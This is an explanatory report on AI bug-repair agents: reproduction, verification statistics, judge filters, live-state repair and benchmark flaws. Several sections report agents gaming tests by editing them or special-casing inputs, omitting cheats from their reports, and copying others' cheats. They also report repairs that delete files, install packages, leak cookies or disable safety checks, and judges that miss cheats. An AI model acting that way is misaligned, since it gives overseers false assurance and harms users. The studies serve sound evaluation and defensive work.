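1. The reproducer reads the failed conversation and writes a synthetic version with no customer data. It runs this ten times against a test account to measure how often the failure occurs, and extends the sample to twenty runs if the failure appears only once. If it never appears, the system stops and leaves the ticket for a person.
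2. The diagnoser works at the same time. It describes what went wrong, what a fix could do with Moneybot's present abilities, and what good behaviour would look like in the long term.
3. The fixer changes the code or Moneybot's instructions. Here it added a rule against stating facts about a customer's account without evidence from a tool or the account data.
4. The verifier installs the change in a temporary copy of the system and repeats the test, with as many runs as the baseline. If the results are poor, the fixer has to try a substantially different approach, up to a set limit.
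5. The publisher opens one pull request for the fix and another for the test, which becomes a permanent check. A sixth agent responds to automated review comments.

A language model judges each reply, because no simple text comparison could recognise every way of guessing. The reproducer also wrote a reworded version of the question to catch a fix that worked only for the original phrasing. People define good behaviour, review the changes, merge them and close the tickets.

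Block reports that in about three months the system helped produce more than 40 verified fixes and found that more than 100 reported failures no longer reproduced. It does not report how many tickets the system attempted, so these counts do not give a success rate. Identifying failures that no longer reproduce may still save engineers from spending a long time on bugs that an earlier change has already fixed.

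### How many clean runs are enough

If a bug appears in a fraction p of independent runs, a useless patch leaves p unchanged, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a bug that appears in 40 percent of runs, the chance of ten clean runs is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. For a bug that appears in 10 percent of runs, it is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so ten clean runs are much weaker evidence that the patch worked.

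To get the chance below 5 percent, n must exceed ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p for rare bugs.

| How often the bug appears | Chance that a useless patch gets ten clean runs | Clean runs needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of runs | 0.6% | 6 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |

The table assumes a known original failure rate, but the team usually has only the baseline runs to estimate it from. Suppose four of ten runs failed before the patch and none of ten failed afterwards. If the patch did nothing, those four failures could have fallen anywhere among the twenty runs. All four come before the patch in 210 of the 4,845 possible arrangements, so the chance of this result is about 4.3 percent. That is still fairly good evidence that the patch worked, but the chance is about seven times the 0.6 percent calculated from a known failure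 rate of 40 percent. If one of twenty runs failed before the patch and none of twenty failed afterwards, the chance is 50 percent. Block requires a substantial improvement over the baseline but does not publish its threshold, so it is unclear whether a case like this would count as verified.

The more patches an agent tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will pass by chance. If a bug appears in 10 percent of runs and an agent tests three useless patches with ten runs each, the chance that at least one patch passes all ten is 72 percent. A team can guard against this by retesting the winning patch with fresh runs.

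The same arithmetic applies to bugs that seem to have disappeared. A failure that still affects 5 percent of conversations has a 60 percent chance of never appearing in ten baseline runs. Some of the 100 or more reports that Block could not reproduce may therefore describe rare failures that customers still encounter, which is a good reason to send such tickets to a person.

Making the bug appear more often is usually more efficient than adding runs. Raising the failure rate from 10 to 40 percent cuts the number of clean runs needed from 29 to 6. This is why Block's test keeps the opening question about wire transfers, which leads Moneybot towards the wrong assumption about the account.

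### Bugs that resist reproduction

Races are among the hardest bugs to reproduce. A race is a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first. If a customer clicks "Pay" twice, both requests may check for an earlier payment before either has recorded one, and the customer pays twice. A test that sends one request at a time will never trigger this. If the timing goes wrong once in a million requests, a busy service may see the fault every day, but a team would need about three million clean runs to get below the 5 percent threshold. An engineer or agent that suspects a particular race can force it by pausing the first request at the critical moment, but they must already have done most of the diagnosis. None of the benchmarks above has separate results for races, so they give little idea of how well agents handle them.

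Other faults appear only under heavy load or with large amounts of data. The slow stock check from Sentry's CHECKOUT-P1 example would finish almost instantly in a test database with 50 products, even without the index. A reproduction test would need to use a realistically large table or check how the database plans to run the query instead of timing it.

Private data can also make a bug hard to reproduce, because the agent may need a record that it should not see or copy into a test. Block writes synthetic conversations instead and, when a failure depends on details such as a balance or an expiring offer, sets them to invented values. This works if someone knows which details matter. If the bug is caused by an odd character in one customer's name, the invented data will probably leave it out.

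When a fault involves another company's service, the team cannot trigger the behaviour it depends on. Sentry's February outage, for example, required Google's model to fail six times in quick succession. A test can replace the service with a mock, a stand-in that returns chosen responses, and have it fail six times in a row. But whoever writes the mock has to know how the real service fails. A mock that returns the wrong kind of error can lead an agent to fix a problem that the real service never causes. Incorrect inputs and mocks are one of the categories that Filippelli and colleagues used to classify 435 failed reproduction tests.

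## Checking whether the patch is correct

A reproduction test covers one failure, and a patch can remove that failure in the wrong way. For example, if an export crashes for customers with no postal address, a patch could stop the crash by leaving those customers out of the file. That patch would pass a test that checks only for a crash. It would probably also pass the older tests, which missed the original bug.

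### How much ordinary tests miss

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often wrong patches pass a benchmark's tests. The study collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard at the end of 2025. Stronger tests, written by a language model, rejected 2,184 of the patches, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

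Two of the researchers then read 100 of the rejected patches. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 handled the main case but missed edge conditions. Most of the rest mishandled data types or values at the limits of a range. One task, from the web framework Django, involved passing a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. Django's own fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed, even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

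The model wrote the stronger tests in two stages. It first wrote tests that ran the lines affected by the fix. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to reject them. Tests from the first stage alone lowered the agents' scores by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and adding the second stage increased the drop to 14.6. The second stage catches more wrong patches because a test can run a line of code without checking its result.

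In 53 of the 500 tasks, the researchers found new tests that were too strict because they required details specific to the developers' own fix. They corrected these tests before the final count. The new tests still reject 15 percent of the patches when those tasks are left out, so the result does not depend on the corrections. But the method needs a known correct fix, so a team cannot use it on a new production bug. The agent's tests for such a bug are probably also weaker than the benchmark's original tests, since the developers who wrote the originals already knew the fix.

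### Gaming the tests

An agent can also make a failing test pass without attempting a real fix. It can edit the test, which *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls test-oracle tampering. Or it can write code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. Most researchers call this special-casing, but the same paper calls it visible-test overfitting.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models cheat to pass tests. It altered the tests to contradict the task description, so a model could pass only by cheating. On realistic tasks with many files, GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54 percent when two tests contradicted each other. The Claude models of the time mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as counting the calls to a function so that it could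 return different results for the same input.

The researchers also tried making the test files read-only, which blocked edits but not special-casing. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting the agent stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory tests from 54 to 9 percent, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

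Models released since then still cheat. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) gave three Claude models impossible versions of short programming problems. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 percent of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 percent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 percent, always by special-casing the tests. On 60 of these problems, adding one sentence that told Sonnet not to do this reduced its cheats from 22 to 1, and it solved the original problems as often as before. When asked for a final report, the models described the special case in all 55 cheats that Ghosh examined. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of their 52 cheats. Asking every repair agent what it changed and why therefore takes little effort and may reveal a good deal.

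These rates could be higher in a large codebase. In ImpossibleBench, when one expected value was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the realistic tasks and 2.9 percent of the short problems.

Most production bugs can be fixed without cheating, so the rates from ImpossibleBench do not apply to them directly. But Lu and colleagues found that agents often write reproduction tests that reject correct patches. An agent that has to pass such a test is in much the same position as one in ImpossibleBench, and can either report that the test is wrong or write incorrect code that passes it.

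Larger tasks give agents more room to game the tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole programs. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, which covered individual features, but often failed hidden tests that combined those features. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a compiler. The gap between visible and hidden test results grew with the size of the program, which is some reassurance for bug repair, where most patches are small.

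### Google's two filters

*Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) describes two filters meant to keep reviewers from wasting time on bad patches from Google's repair agent.

The first filter is abstention, which means not attempting bugs that the system is unlikely to fix. Before any repair begins, a small language model reads the bug report, but not the code, and estimates the probability that the repair will succeed. If the estimate is below 0.5, the agent does not attempt the repair. The model's instructions list five criteria, which the researchers drew up from 50 other bugs: a clear problem, a precise location, a simple fix in one place, enough detail to reproduce the failure, and a self-contained report.

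The second filter checks each finished patch in several steps:

1. The system builds the program and runs the tests that depend directly on the changed files. If the bug came with a reproduction test, it runs that instead.
2. It discards the patch if the agent's own last test run failed.
3. A language model writes a fix specification, a description of what a correct fix should do. It works from the bug report and the original version of the files that the agent changed, without seeing the patch or the true fix.
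4. Another call to the model judges the patch against this specification and the test results. It returns a yes or no, an explanation, and a confidence score based on the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

The researchers tried the filters on 174 bugs reported by Google employees, with 20 repair attempts for each. A patch counted as successful if it passed a reproduction test that the agent had never seen. Such a patch is plausible but not necessarily correct, though the researchers say plausibility and correctness closely match in Google's code.

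| Patches that remain | Bugs left | Success rate of a single patch |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 174 | 0.11 |
| After abstention | 39 | 0.21 |
| After abstention and a yes from the judge | 33 | 0.29 |
| After abstention, with a confidence score in the top quarter | 25 | 0.35 |
| After abstention, with a confidence score in the top tenth | 12 | 0.53 |

Validation without abstention raised the rate to 0.29 at the strictest cutoff. Most of the benefit came from the confidence score, since builds and tests alone reached only 0.14 and adding the judge's yes-or-no verdict raised that to 0.16.

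The filters also discard correct fixes. Without them, the system fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once in 20 attempts, and the published rates imply that abstention discarded about 30 of those 47. The best figure in the table is imprecise because it rests on few bugs. If it were simply 6 successes out of 12, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 25 to 75 percent.

Cambronero and colleagues also tested validation on 198 null-pointer bugs from a live deployment. These bugs occur when a program tries to use a value that does not exist, and their automatic reports include a stack trace. The researchers assumed all the bugs were worth attempting, so they did not use abstention. The acceptance rate rose from 0.38 with builds and tests to 0.62 with the judge at its strictest cutoff. The engineers responsible for the code decided whether a patch was acceptable, and the researchers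 decided for patches those engineers had not reviewed.

### What a filter does to the odds

Odds make it easier to compare filters that start from different success rates. If a patch is correct with probability *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). A filter that keeps a fraction *a* of the correct patches and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones multiplies the odds by *a* / *b*. Google's validation raised *p* from 0.11 to 0.29, which took the odds from about 0.12 to 0.41, an increase by a factor of about 3.3.

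The same calculation can separate the steps:

| Step | Success rate | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Builds and existing tests, human-reported bugs | 0.11 to 0.14 | 1.3 |
| Judge at strictest cutoff, human-reported bugs | 0.14 to 0.29 | 2.5 |
| Judge at strictest cutoff, null-pointer bugs | 0.38 to 0.62 | 2.7 |
| Judge at strictest cutoff, bugs with a reproduction test | 0.50 to 0.62 | 1.6 |

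The factors are only approximate, because they are Google's averages across bugs used as simple probabilities, and the set of bugs shrinks as the filters remove patches.

Even so, in the first row, passing the existing tests barely changed the odds that a patch was correct. The last row covers 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. The patches for these bugs had already passed a genuine reproduction test, which had presumably removed the easier mistakes and left the judge with harder ones. For data races, the judge was not meaningfully better than the test. The researchers suggest that a patch that adds a lock can stop the race and pass the judge's check, but delay other parts of the program longer than a Google engineer would accept.

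The agent's success rate before filtering matters as much as the filter. A filter that multiplies the odds of success by 3.3 raises a success rate of 0.80 to 0.93, but raises 0.11 only to 0.29. Raising 0.11 to 0.95 would require a filter that multiplies the odds by more than 150. A team that wants to rely on automatic checks will therefore gain more by choosing bugs that its agent usually fixes than by adding another judge to a weak agent.

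A second judge with the same factor would raise the rate from 0.29 to about 0.57, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. If it approved exactly the same patches, it would add nothing.

### When one model judges another

The Django example gives good reason to doubt that independence, because 25 patches from leading agents left out the same conversion. A judge built on a similar model might well overlook it too, since neither the bug report nor the test mentioned non-text passwords.

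Google's fix specification is partly a defence against this, because it gives the judge a standard that does not come from the patch. The judge wrongly approved 28 percent of the bad patches with the specification, compared with 64 percent for a version without one. That version also read the agent's full history, including the agent's justification for the patch, so the specification may not explain the whole difference.

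The specification can miss a cause that lies outside the files the agent chose to edit, because the model writes it from those files. If an agent tried to fix Sentry's CHECKOUT-P1 timeout in the payment code, the specification would be based on the payment code, even though the missing index was in the inventory service.

Judges do better at spotting blatant cheating. In Ghosh's study, a judge running on Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats, most of them written by Sonnet, while fixed rules caught 27. An explicit special case is easy to recognise in a short program, even for the model that wrote it. Zhong and colleagues report that older judges caught only 42 to 65 percent of cheats on the realistic tasks in ImpossibleBench.

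Catching one agent's cheat may not stop other agents from cheating if they can see it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026), Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat. Some could read a shared record of their teammates' code. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

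In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated anyway, likely in part because they could see a method that passed the test. The result depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest code could pass, so the figures can't be used to predict how often this would happen in a repair pipeline. But many pipelines show an agent earlier patches, either as examples or as failed attempts to improve on. Google's agent avoids the problem by making its attempts separately. If an agent needs to know why the last patch failed before it retries, it may be safer to give it the reason without the code.

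### Edits that break working code

An agent can also damage correct code. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (September 2026), Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon gave two models short C++ programs from programming contests, some correct and some faulty. They asked each model to fix any bugs, gave it the result as a new program, and repeated this until the model found nothing to change, started cycling through the same versions, or reached a limit.

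The repair rate is the chance that one round turns a faulty program into a correct one, and the damage rate is the chance that it turns a correct program into a faulty one. The worst result among runs that began with correct code came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct making one small edit at a time, with a damage rate of 0.424 and a repair rate of 0.041. Because these programs all started out correct, the repair rate here is the rate at which the model undid its own damage. If both rates stayed the same in every round, the share of correct programs would settle at 0.041 / (0.041 + 0.424), or about 9 percent.

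Other settings were less destructive. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from faulty programs and rewrote the whole file each time, it repaired programs more often (0.101) than it damaged them (0.073). Small edits also led to more loops. In one loop, the model added 1 to a length, labeled the change a mistake in the next round, removed it, and then began again.

Both models are small and much less capable than current ones. The typical program had about 40 lines, and the models had no tests, error report or memory of earlier rounds, whereas a production agent usually has all three. The rates are therefore weak evidence about current repair agents in normal use. They are more relevant to false alarms, where an agent is told to fix working code. Requiring a failing reproduction test before the agent may edit anything would prevent most of the damage in such cases.

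A patch that fixes a real bug can still contain changes the fix does not need. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful patches from 18 models in November 2026. They undid each block of changed lines separately and reran the benchmark's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, meaning that the benchmark's tests did not depend on them. When the researchers ran the program with and without these blocks on new inputs, 89 percent of the blocks changed its behaviour, for example by raising or hiding an error. An agent could therefore introduce a regression in an unneeded block and still pass every benchmark test. The agents' own tests caught 73 percent of the bugs that the researchers planted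 in needed code, but only 31 percent of those in unneeded code.

Developers also include unneeded code in their patches, and slightly more of it than agents when judged by the tests alone. Under a stricter check, which also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developers' own fix, agents did worse by about 4.5 percentage points. That check favours developers because it uses their fix as the standard. The evidence does not show that agents are clearly worse than people in this respect, but nobody would look at the extra changes in an unreviewed patch.

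Removing unneeded code automatically is risky too. When Goel and colleagues removed every block that neither the agent's own tests nor the project's older tests required, they eliminated two thirds of the unneeded code, but 11 percent of the patches stopped working. When they asked the model to justify each change and drop any it could not justify, only 1.8 percent broke, but the model found just a third of the unneeded code. They also cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which project maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests.

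### Checks beyond the test suite

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. Nobody has to specify the right answer in advance, which makes it a good way to find side effects. For the export bug, the old and new versions should produce identical files for every customer with an address. If any of these files differ, the patch has changed something it shouldn't have.

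The method cannot determine which version is right. For customers without an address, the output has to change, but someone still has to decide whether the new output is what users need. A production team has only the faulty version to compare with, but researchers can avoid this decision by comparing a patch with a known correct fix. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did so on two versions of SWE-bench and, with the help of a corrected program for reading test results, found 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing.

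Fuzzing feeds a program large numbers of random or deliberately strange inputs and watches for crashes, hangs and memory errors. It reaches cases that neither a developer nor an agent would think to test. Fuzzing alone misses wrong answers that cause no crash, so it would accept an export with customers missing. Combining it with differential testing helps, because the old version's output then serves as the expected result for every input that the old version handles correctly.

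Replaying recorded traffic through the original and patched versions tests the inputs that real users send, in realistic proportions. It would be a good test of the CHECKOUT-P1 repair if the test database were large enough for the missing index to matter. However, many requests have side effects. Replaying a payment could charge the customer again, so the team has to replace the payment provider with a mock, and the replay then cannot detect faults in how the software interacts with the real provider. Recordings also contain private data and omit anything that users didn't do during the recording. A canary release avoids some of these problems by sending a small share of live requests to the new version, but it exposes real users to the patch.

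A formal specification states in mathematical terms what the program must do. A proof checker can establish that the code satisfies it for every possible input, which testing cannot do. Writing a full specification for a checkout service would be a huge task, but a team could specify one important property, such as that the service never charges a customer twice for the same order. A patch that broke this rule would fail the check even if the fault occurred only after a rare combination of events, as long as the specification modelled those events. The check would cover only that property, so a patch that stopped charging customers altogether would still pass.

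## Repairing a program while it is running

A program may crash many times before a source-code patch reaches production. Live-state repair, which changes the running program's state but not its code, can keep it going in the meantime. When an unhandled error is about to end the program, the system pauses it, and a language model reads the error and the variables' current values. The model then writes a short piece of code that changes those values so the program can continue.

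The appeal of repairing a running program is clearest for a server that handles many users at once, such as one running vLLM, a program that provides language models as a service. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22773 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, anyone who could send images to certain vLLM servers could shut them down with a single one-pixel image. OSV's *GHSA-grg2-63fw-f2qr* (2026) reports that the image had a height of 1, a width of 1 and 3 colour channels, but the code assumed that the channels came first. The code therefore calculated that the image data had 17 parts instead of 9. Splitting the data failed, no code handled the error, and the server's main process ended.

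Every other request on the server failed with it. *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that could inspect the paused program might have detected the mismatch, rejected the one bad request and let the others finish. The bug would remain, though, and the next one-pixel image would trigger another pause and call to the model. Developers can also prevent this crash without a model by checking the image's size or handling the error where it occurs, so live repair is more useful for errors that nobody anticipated.

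### Healer

*Towards Agentic Runtime Healing* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with a system called Healer. When line *i* of a program fails with its variables in state *S*, Healer sends the model the source code, the error message, the failing line and *S*. The model writes replacement code, which Healer runs in *S* to produce a new state, *S′*. The program then continues from line *i* + 1 with *S′*. If the replacement code also fails, the program ends with an error as usual.

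In one example, a tool for collecting system logs crashed because the folder it tried to create already existed. Healer's code created a folder with "_tmp" added to the name instead, so the tool could save its logs.

On 1,185 errors in small programs, GPT-4 kept the program running in 72.8 percent of cases and produced the right result in 39.6 percent. Ignoring the error and carrying on gave the right result in only 4.3 percent, so the model did more than prevent crashes. But most of the programs were self-contained exercises, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

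### HealBench

Tan and colleagues built HealBench to test live repair on real software. They ran the tests of open-source Python projects and collected 22,341 errors, then removed duplicates, errors unrelated to a known bug, and errors that left no running process to repair. The remaining 265 errors come from 18 repositories, and each has a reproduction test.

When an error occurs, the program pauses inside an isolated container. The agent works outside the container with a read-only copy of the source code. It can run code in the paused program to inspect variables, submit a repair, or give up and let the original error propagate. After a repair, the program continues past the failed statement without retrying it, so the repair has to supply whatever that statement would have produced.

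One error came from Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. The code tried to get the renderer, the component that does the drawing, from a subfigure that didn't have one. The agent found in another source file that the parent figure held the renderer, and changed the one variable that held the subfigure to hold its parent instead. The developers' fix permanently gave subfigures access to the renderer.

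Tan and colleagues tested Healer and three general coding agents, each with three models. Each cell in the table gives the share of errors after which the interrupted operation finished, then the share after which the test also passed.

| System | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | 29.4% / 17.0% | 24.9% / 10.9% | 7.9% / 4.9% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 36.6% / 24.5% | 20.4% / 16.2% | 32.8% / 25.3% |
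| OpenHands | 29.8% / 21.5% | 9.4% / 8.3% | 15.5% / 12.1% |
| Codex | 38.1% / 28.7% | 20.0% / 15.5% | 26.4% / 20.8% |

The best combination, Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra, resumed execution in 38.11 percent of cases and passed the test in 28.68 percent. Of the 101 programs it resumed, 25 failed the test. In production, such a program might give users wrong answers without producing another error report.

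The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of projects. Two data-analysis libraries, pandas and NumPy, account for 62 percent of the errors, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra passed the test in only 24 of those 164 cases, compared with 52 of 101 in the other 16 projects. The rates may also be somewhat low because they count 407 infrastructure errors, out of 3,180 runs, as failures. Tan and colleagues ran each combination only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

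### A repair that switches off later checks

A repair can pass its test and still affect work unrelated to the original error. Tan and colleagues give an example from Pillow, a Python image library. Pillow raised an error when an image file ended sooner than expected. The agent's repair turned on LOAD_TRUNCATED_IMAGES, an option that lets Pillow load incomplete files, and the program continued.

However, the option applies to the whole program. If a photo site were repaired this way after one customer's upload was cut short, it would accept incomplete files from every customer until somebody restarted it or turned the option off. It would also skip some checks for damage. A PNG image file consists of chunks, each with a checksum, a number that lets a program detect whether the data has changed. With the option on, Pillow skips the checksums of ancillary chunks, which a viewer does not need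 to display the picture.

A test that opens one incomplete image would pass, and damaged uploads would no longer raise errors. Rejecting the one bad file would have avoided this.

### How HealGuard tracks a repair

Tan and colleagues designed HealGuard to catch such effects. It uses taint analysis, a security technique that marks untrusted values and follows them through a program.

1. Developers list the operations they want to protect and specify the input that matters for each. For deleting a file, this is the file's path. For a safety check, it is the condition that determines whether the check runs.
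2. The model has to write its repair in HealCore, a restricted form of Python without features that make code hard to analyse. HealGuard rejects any other code before it runs.
3. After the repair runs, HealGuard marks every location in the program's state whose value has changed, and every location that the repair wrote to. Anything the program later computes from a marked value is also marked.
4. Before the program resumes, HealGuard searches the source code for a route from a marked value to a protected input. If it finds one, it rejects the repair and raises the original error.
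5. If the search is inconclusive, the program resumes under monitoring. HealGuard stops it at a protected operation unless it can establish that the input does not depend on the repair.

In the Pillow example, developers would protect the condition that decides whether to verify a checksum. The repair wrote to the option that this condition reads, so HealGuard should reject it. HealGuard marks every location a repair writes to, even if the value ends up unchanged, so it should also reject a more careful repair that turned the option on for one image and then off again.

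HealGuard tracks data but not most of the decisions that data influences. If a repaired value determines whether the program deletes a file, but not which file, HealGuard does not mark the file's path. Developers would have to protect that decision separately. The current implementation also records changes mainly by variable name, so it can miss changes inside objects.

### What HealGuard caught

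Across all twelve combinations, 545 runs passed their tests, and HealGuard flagged 95 of them (17.4 percent). A flag means that a changed value might reach a protected operation, so some of these repairs may have been harmless. Others clearly went too far. When the web browser qutebrowser failed to read a cache file, the repair deleted the file before reporting the error. The test checked only the error message. In Pillow, a repair tried to install a missing package. Another repair copied a set of cookies correctly but also printed their values, which could expose a user's login session.

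Tan and colleagues tested HealGuard on 684 cases they constructed, half of them unsafe. It caught all 342 unsafe cases but blocked 234 of the 342 safe ones, a false positive rate of 68.42 percent. Most of the false alarms came from the monitoring stage, which blocks an operation whenever it cannot establish that the input is independent. The source-code search alone raised only 12 false alarms but missed 165 unsafe cases.

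Tan and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable because a blocked repair simply leaves the program with its original error. That is true if HealGuard rejects the repair before the program resumes. If it blocks the repair later, the program may already have used the repaired values in unprotected operations.

The perfect detection rate is also limited evidence, because the 684 cases were variations on templates with artificial protected operations. A manual review of 265 real runs is more informative. It found 17 unsafe repairs, all of which HealGuard had flagged, but HealGuard had also flagged 49 of the 248 safe runs. And 17 is a small sample, so a guard that missed 16 percent of unsafe repairs would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching them all.

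HealGuard made these decisions on recorded runs, so the experiments did not test whether it can stop a harmful operation in time. It would also have blocked some successful repairs, including 14 of the 76 runs in which Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra passed the tests.

### What failed attempts leave behind

HealBench does not automatically undo every change made by a failed repair. It runs the repair with a temporary set of variable names and copies them back only if the code finishes. But those names can refer to objects the paused program also uses, such as lists, and changes to these objects take effect immediately. If a repair adds an order to a list and then fails on its next line, the order stays in the list, and a second attempt may add it again.

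The same applies to code that an agent runs only to inspect the program, and to effects outside the program, such as a deleted file or a sent message. HealGuard also leaves changes in place when it rejects a repair. These changes can accumulate, since the median run with GPT-5.6 Terra recorded four to seven crashes, depending on the agent. Rolling back to an earlier release would not help, because the source code never changed. A restart would clear the program's memory but not restore a deleted file.

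A safer design would keep each attempt separate until it succeeds. *NetAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes and runs code to analyse network traffic. The system saves only the results that the code explicitly records, and discards temporary variables and files. Keeping attempts separate is easier for an analysis tool that doesn't change its source data than for a server that is handling users' requests.

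### When to continue and when to crash

*Technical Perspective*, a commentary in a computing journal, argues that users often need a program to keep working after an error. Many programmers think a program should stop at the first sign of an error, but according to the commentary, stopping mainly serves developers, who want to find the fault close to where it occurred. Its example is a picture editor, whose users can see whether the result is acceptable.

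Live repair suits servers that handle each request separately and keep no data between requests. Evidence for this predates language models. *Automatic Runtime Error Repair and Containment via Recovery Shepherding* (Long, Sidiroglou-Douskos and Rinard, 2014) tested a system with simple fixed rules, such as returning zero when a program divided by zero. The system kept applications running through 17 of 18 real errors. In 14 of the 18, the repair effectively skipped the item that had caused the error, such as a network packet or an email, and the program went on to the next. The developers' own fixes often did the same. The vLLM crash is similar, since rejecting one image need not affect any other request.

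Long computations are another good candidate for live repair because a crash can destroy hours of work. *DaiFu* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied it to programs that train AI models. Training resumed within four seconds on average, whereas returning to a saved checkpoint took minutes or longer. The system recovered from 31 of 32 crashes, but developers supplied the repairs, so the result shows that keeping the program running is useful, not that a model can fix it. The method also requires the program's state to be intact when the error occurs. If a bug has already erased part of the trained model, resuming will not restore it.

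When a program handles payments, crashing is usually safer than continuing with a guessed value. Suppose a shop's program fails because an exchange rate is missing, and a repair sets the rate to 1. A 5,000-yen order could then become a 5,000-dollar charge. A crash might leave the order unfinished, but staff can find and retry it, while the wrong charge would look like an ordinary sale. If developers make the amount a protected input, HealGuard should stop the program before it charges the customer.

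The same caution applies to writing data. By default, the PostgreSQL database deliberately crashes if it cannot confirm that changed data has reached the disk. On some operating systems, a second attempt may report success even though the data is gone, according to postgresqlco.nf's *data sync retry*. After the crash, PostgreSQL can rebuild the data from its log of changes. A repair that kept the database running could hide the loss until the log no longer held the changes needed to recover the data.

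## Success rates on benchmarks

On HealBench, the best system repaired a running program in fewer than a third of cases. Agents that repair source code score much higher on the best-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, where the top result had reached 80.9 percent by February 2026. That figure is a poor estimate of the share of production bugs an agent would fix, because the benchmark has faults and leaves out much of the work involved.

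### How a repair benchmark works

Most repair benchmarks replay bugs that developers have already fixed. The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, pairs issues (written reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source Python projects with the pull requests that resolved them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. It cannot see the tests that will judge its patch, which are of two kinds:

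- tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved
- regression tests, which pass both before and after the developers' fix and so detect damage to other features

The agent resolves an issue only if every test passes, and its score is the share of issues it resolves.

Benchmark operators also have to keep the answers away from the agent. The research group Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of each repository's history that contains the real fix, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Scores also depend on the software around the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

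### Why SWE-bench Verified stopped being useful

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the tasks in the original SWE-bench were unfair. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI once argued that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by themselves, but it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

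Some tests rejected correct patches. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name not given in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. Another task describes one fault in SymPy, a mathematics library, but tests for three, because the developers had fixed all three in one pull request.

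About 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are faulty. If an agent could never pass them using only the issue and the code, the highest possible score would be about 84 percent, and the leading models were already close to that.

The other problem was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For comparison, the record on the whole benchmark had risen by 30 tasks in the previous six months. In one of the 31, the tests required a parameter, edit_only, that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. Each model could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks.

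Overly strict tests lower scores, while memorised answers and weak tests raise them. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and they can change which agent ranks first. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that weak tests made 24 percent of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

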